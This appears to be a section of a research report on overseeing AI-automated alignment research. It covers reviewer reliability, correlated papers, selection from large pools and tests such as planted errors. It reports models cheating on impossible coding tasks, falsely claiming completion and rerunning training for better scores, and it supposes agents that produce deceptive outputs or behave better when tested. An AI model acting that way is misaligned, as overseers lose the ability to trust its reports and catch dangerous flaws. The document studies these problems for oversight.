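Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29 percent of cases. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes misbehavior in current models mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, not to deliberate sabotage. Reviewers can still catch many of these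 errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues think this will change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

Human researchers at different institutions make different mistakes and criticize each other's work, but copies of one agent have the same training and may all make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by AI agents, each presenting evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Unknown to the overseers, all ten depend on one theory of how AI agents behave. If the overseers treat the papers as independent, they will be far too confident, even if every paper is correct given the theory.

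A hypothetical example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose the overseers start with a 20 percent probability that the new agent is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each of the ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds, so together they divide the odds by 1,024 (2¹⁰), and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02 percent.

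Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is false, and that if it is, a scheming agent would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. A scheming agent is then about 0.10 times as likely as a safe one to produce all ten results (0.9/1,024 + 0.1). The odds of scheming fall only to about 1 to 40, a probability of 2.5 percent, which is a hundred times the first estimate. A thousand more papers based on the same theory could not bring it below 2.4 percent.

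Overseers who suspect such a problem could trust the papers less, which would prevent false confidence but waste much of the agents' work. They would also have to know how much to discount. The probability of scheming would be 0.3 percent if the theory had a 1 percent chance of being false, and 7 percent if it had a 30 percent chance. That probability depends almost entirely on how much the overseers doubt the theory, and the ten papers contain no information about how much they should.

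Real connections between papers may be harder to spot than a theory they all share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them seem related. Overseers could instead have an agent pick a few key papers for them to study closely, but they would then have to trust its choice.

### More papers, fewer checks

Agents can also produce research faster than people can check it. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model what happens to peer review under this kind of pressure. In their model, a thorough check reveals a paper's true value, while a quick judgment adds random error. If reviewers thoroughly check a share q of the papers, the correlation between scores and true value is:

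correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

Here r is the variance of the error in quick judgments divided by the variance of true value. An r of 3 corresponds to a single-reviewer ICC of 0.25. Suppose reviewers can thoroughly check 100 papers a month. With 100 papers to review, the correlation is 1. With 200 papers it falls to 0.76, and with 1,000 to 0.54, close to the 0.50 that quick judgments alone would give.

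In practice, the decline would probably come sooner. In the formula, every score is a blend of a thorough check and a quick judgment, but You et al. describe reviewers who check some papers and guess about the rest. In that case the exponent drops out, and the correlation at 200 papers is 0.63.

In the model, as thorough checks become rarer, authors gain more from making a paper look good and less from making it correct. Past a certain point, their best choice is to put no effort into correctness. A conference can reach that point while its past record still looks excellent. Training could push AI agents toward the same behavior much faster than career incentives push people.

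You et al. conclude that AI reviewers should carry out checks, such as comparing a paper with its code, rather than try to predict human scores. AI checks can be gamed too. You et al. cite a 2024 NeurIPS experiment in which an AI assistant helped authors complete a checklist. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could satisfy it with made-up justifications.

People may be unable to follow some arguments even with unlimited time. Bowkis and colleagues expect that solutions for superhuman AI might use concepts unfamiliar to any human reviewer. A reviewer could then only decide whether to trust the conclusion.

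Reviewers' mistakes have seldom been irreversible in science, because later experiments usually expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on such correction, because an overly optimistic assessment may lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

### Is evaluating research easier than doing it?

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, has long argued that people can supervise AI research because evaluating work is easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he observes that people can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and can tell who is winning a game they play badly.

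Leike applies this to research using the NeurIPS experiment. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. The two committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94 percent for papers selected for talks or spotlights. He calls this "incredibly high" agreement for so little effort, and notes that people who compare language models' answers for OpenAI agree only 70 to 80 percent of the time.

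Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because most of it comes from rejecting papers. Committees choosing at random would have agreed on about 65 percent of accept-or-reject decisions. The 94 percent figure appears to be the share of all papers on which the committees agreed about whether to give a talk or spotlight. Random choice would also have produced 94 percent, since each committee picked only about 3 percent of the papers.

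The comparison with OpenAI's labelers also reverses after correcting for chance. If labelers choose the better of two answers, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, so agreement of 70 to 80 percent corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.4 to 0.6. The NeurIPS committees had a kappa of 0.35. Leike is right that a few hours of reviewing produced real information about months of work, but only a modest amount.

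His other argument, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that if people can't recognize good alignment research, human researchers are in trouble as well, because someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), suggests a partial answer. When people evaluate a colleague's work, they usually have good reason to believe that the colleague is trying to get it right. They may not have good reason to believe this about an AI agent, so they need to be better at judging the work itself.

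Leike acknowledges several exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than producing it. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether one is genuine. A malicious AI could plant a weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

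He has since become more optimistic overall, but in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he writes that his team spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision of hard tasks without clear criteria and got almost nowhere. He counts automated alignment research among these tasks. However, he thinks developers can work around the difficulty by focusing on areas where they can measure progress, letting agents try many ideas and filtering the results, and having agents replicate the most interesting findings many times.

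Filtering and replication both help with random error, but they help less if the filter and the replications share the original agent's mistakes. If ten copies of one agent repeat an experiment, they will expose a lucky result but not a bad assumption in the design.

### Which kinds of research can people judge?

Carlsmith's case for optimism depends on the type of research. He distinguishes three types:

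- In *number-go-up* research, the main question is whether a clear measurement improved, as in the two published experiments with automated alignment researchers.
- In *normal science*, people ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. Mathematics also belongs here, because people are fairly good at checking proofs.
- In *conceptual research*, people have to judge an argument without an experiment or proof to settle it, as in philosophy or forecasts of the distant future.

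Carlsmith thinks humanity has evaluated normal science well and conceptual research poorly. Much alignment research is normal science, and in some ways it is easier than biology or physics because researchers can look inside a model, change it and repeat an experiment within hours. He therefore proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to improve methods for evaluating conceptual work.

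Bowkis and colleagues would object that empirical work depends on conceptual judgments, such as which behaviors to test. Carlsmith partly agrees, because he thinks any argument that an AI system is safe is at least partly conceptual. They therefore disagree mostly about how many of these judgments people would have to hand over to AI, and how soon. Carlsmith's goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and he is cautiously optimistic that reaching this goal will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

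Carlsmith's claim is about how fields progress over decades, so the weak record of grant panels and journals doesn't refute it. The reviewers of the arsenic paper were wrong, but other laboratories exposed the error within two years by repeating the work. Repeating the work could also expose errors in alignment methods that fail visibly in today's models, but it might not when a system behaves well until it has the power to do serious harm.

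Carlsmith also suggests judging how the work was produced as well as the work itself. A reader who can't check a textbook on string theory can consider the authors' reputations and who reviewed it. Similarly, researchers could train an AI agent on moderately difficult problems, test it on harder ones they can still grade, and use the results to decide whether to trust it on problems they can't grade. This doesn't work if the agent deliberately behaves better on tests. Studying the agent's internal workings could help detect such deception, although Carlsmith says an AI able to manipulate its own internal states might defeat this too.

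### Picking the best of a thousand

More outputs make checking harder but also give reviewers more to choose from. Suppose agents produce 1,000 pieces of research, and the average review scores have an ICC of 0.25. If reviewers' errors are random, the scores correlate with true quality at 0.5, the square root of the ICC.

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected largest of n values drawn from a bell curve. On average, the top score is about (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.24 for 1,000 outputs and 1.54 for 10. Because scores correlate with quality at 0.5, the top-scoring output's expected true quality is only half as many standard deviations above average as its score. That is about 1.6 for the best of 1,000 outputs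 and 0.8 for the best of 10.

Even these poor reviewers can choose an output from 1,000 that is better than about 95 percent of the others. Their choice has only about a 3 percent chance of being below average, compared with about 20 percent when they choose from 10. The truly best of 1,000 outputs is expected to be 3.24 standard deviations above average, and the reviewers' choice achieves only half of that gain.

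The table shows the winner's expected quality under three assumptions. In the second column, reviewers make only random errors. In the third, half of their agreement comes from a shared taste for fashionable topics, which is unrelated to merit. In the last, one output in 1,000 has a hidden flaw that makes it 2 standard deviations worse than average but look so impressive that every reviewer ranks it first.

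| Number of outputs | Random error only | With a shared taste | With rare outputs that fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 1.4 | −2.0 |

When reviewers share a preference for fashionable work, a larger pool of outputs still helps, but less. Rare deceptive outputs do much more harm. A pool of 10 has only a 1 percent chance of containing one, but a pool of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance, and reviewers will choose a deceptive output if the pool contains one. Adding reviewers doesn't help, since these outputs fool all of them.

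Training for approval could make deceptive outputs more common. If they made up 1 in 100 outputs instead of 1 in 1,000, the winner from a pool of 100 would have an expected quality of −0.8. A different kind of evidence can help far more than another opinion of the same kind. If a separate test caught 90 percent of the deceptive outputs and rejected none of the good ones, the expected quality of the winner from a pool of 1,000 would rise from −0.7 to 1.3 at the original rate of 1 in 1,000.

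Researchers have studied the same problem in language models, which often produce several answers and return the one that an automatic scorer rates highest. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the safe amount of selection depends on how often very large scoring errors occur. One can select as hard as one likes if they are extremely rare, as on a bell curve, but selection should be limited if they are much more common than that, which is called having "heavy tails". *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error is independent of true value and has thin enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, then selecting for ever higher scores raises expected true value without limit.

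*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where true value does have a limit. As the pool grows, the chosen answer keeps improving if the scorer's errors follow a bell curve, but eventually falls back to the pool's average if they are heavy-tailed. If errors are largest for the worst answers, the chosen answer can be worse than a random one, even with bell-curve errors. This happened in one of the paper's simulations even though the scorer's rank accuracy was 83 percent.

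Gui and colleagues tested learned scorers on answers to problems in mathematics, science, coding and other areas, and found few real failures, all in coding. They found another when they hid the questions from one scorer and gave it only the answers to mathematics problems. That scorer was most accurate when it picked from 4 answers, and about 6 percentage points less accurate when it picked from 256. Its accuracy did not clearly decline when it could also see the questions.

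These results are encouraging for selection, with two reservations. The pools contained at most 256 answers, and Gui and colleagues show that results from a pool of any size can't establish what would happen in a larger one. A computer could also check the answers, which isn't possible for much alignment research. Nobody has measured whether human reviewers of alignment research make rare, very large errors. An ICC can't show this because it describes agreement across all the works, while selection from a large pool depends on the few with the highest scores. Even with a pool of 64, the chosen answer comes from the top 1 percent of scores about half the time.

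### Where the comparison with grant panels fails

Grant panels and overseers of AI research both have to judge more work than they can check, but a funder can tolerate far more mistakes. Most of its wrong awards go to proposals almost as good as the ones that should have won, and one great success can make up for many failures. A safety assessment may depend on every one of its main claims. If it rests on 20 claims, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 36 percent.

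The record of peer review probably understates how badly a similar process could perform for research done by AI agents. Grant applicants learn what panels like from a handful of decisions, but developers can train an agent on thousands of human judgments. The agents may also all be copies of one model, so they would lack the applicants' variety of backgrounds.

In other ways, overseers of AI have an advantage over grant reviewers. They can look at results and not just a plan. They can read an agent's complete records, rerun its experiments and give the same problem to a different model. They can also test an agent on hundreds of problems before trusting it, which no funder could ask of an applicant. Grant panels have performed poorly without this information, so their performance doesn't show how well people could judge research with it.

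### What a lottery could do

A random draw like those in New Zealand and Switzerland could help a developer decide which research directions to pursue. If reviewers can't rank the promising ones, choosing among them at random loses little. A draw could also prevent all the computing power from going to ten versions of one fashionable idea. A wrong choice at this stage wastes some effort but doesn't put an unsafe system into use.

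Drawing lots can't establish that a safety claim is true. A funder can reasonably support either of two tied proposals, but if reviewers can't tell whether a system is safe, the evidence is insufficient. Tossing a coin could let the developer proceed without any new information.

### Testing the reviewers

Developers therefore need to know how often their reviewers are wrong, and they can't learn this from whether the reviewers agree. Researchers have proposed several tests and tried some of them.

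Held-out tests have the best record so far. In the larger of the two experiments on automated alignment researchers, the top-ranked methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues caution that the methods might still harm unmeasured abilities. They also say they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

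Replication helps guard against lucky results and cheating. It also tests the reviewers, if someone records which findings they approved and checks how many replicate. For that purpose, a different model or an independent human team should repeat the work, preferably using a different method. The replicators also need the complete records, because Epoch AI found that agents had repeated training runs to get better scores.

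Planting errors in papers is a direct way to measure what reviewers miss. Journals have tried this with human reviewers, who found about three of nine errors, and AAAI tried it with an AI system that found 64 percent. According to Leike's 2022 essay, OpenAI used a similar method on people who grade language models, deliberately making some answers better or worse to see whether the graders could tell. He also reports that AI-written critiques helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they found alone, though the tasks were not hard for people.

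Alignment research could use a more demanding version of this test. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide errors throughout a set of research papers, while another team searches for them with AI assistance. Carlsmith suggests adding subtle mistakes to philosophical arguments to see whether AI assistance helps people find the ones they had missed. He also mentions a related experiment, already carried out, that tested whether auditing methods could detect hidden objectives in language models. That experiment tested people's ability to find a flaw in a model rather than in a paper about a model.

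Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch 64 percent of the planted errors and find 16 real ones, there were probably about 25 real errors (16/0.64), of which 9 remain. But this assumes the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. If the AI that produced the research was trained for human approval, its real errors are probably harder to find, so the estimate would be too low.

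Problems with known answers avoid some of this difficulty, because the errors arise naturally. Agents could work on a question that researchers have already answered, if the answer was not in the agents' training data. Reviewers who don't know the answer would judge the agents' work. Carlsmith gives the example of recent results in string theory. Physicists from other specialties would try to obtain the right results with an AI's help, and string theorists would know whether they had succeeded. Researchers could use the same approach to test debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge.

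Two recent studies have done part of this. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' study of open-ended research and Epoch AI's test of AI research both gave agents problems that people had already solved in unpublished or very recent work. But both tested the agents, and the graders already knew the human answer. A test of reviewers would have to hide that answer from them.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing whether agents can combine connected evidence by asking them to forecast groups of related events. This would address the problem of the ten papers more directly than tests of single papers do, because a reviewer could judge every paper correctly and still combine their evidence badly.

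Any such test needs many cases if a mistake could do serious harm. Reviewers who miss 1 percent of serious flaws would have about a 90 percent chance of catching every flaw in a test with ten, so a perfect result would prove little. To show with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than 1 percent, they would have to catch about 300 flaws in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even then, the result would apply only to flaws like those in the test.
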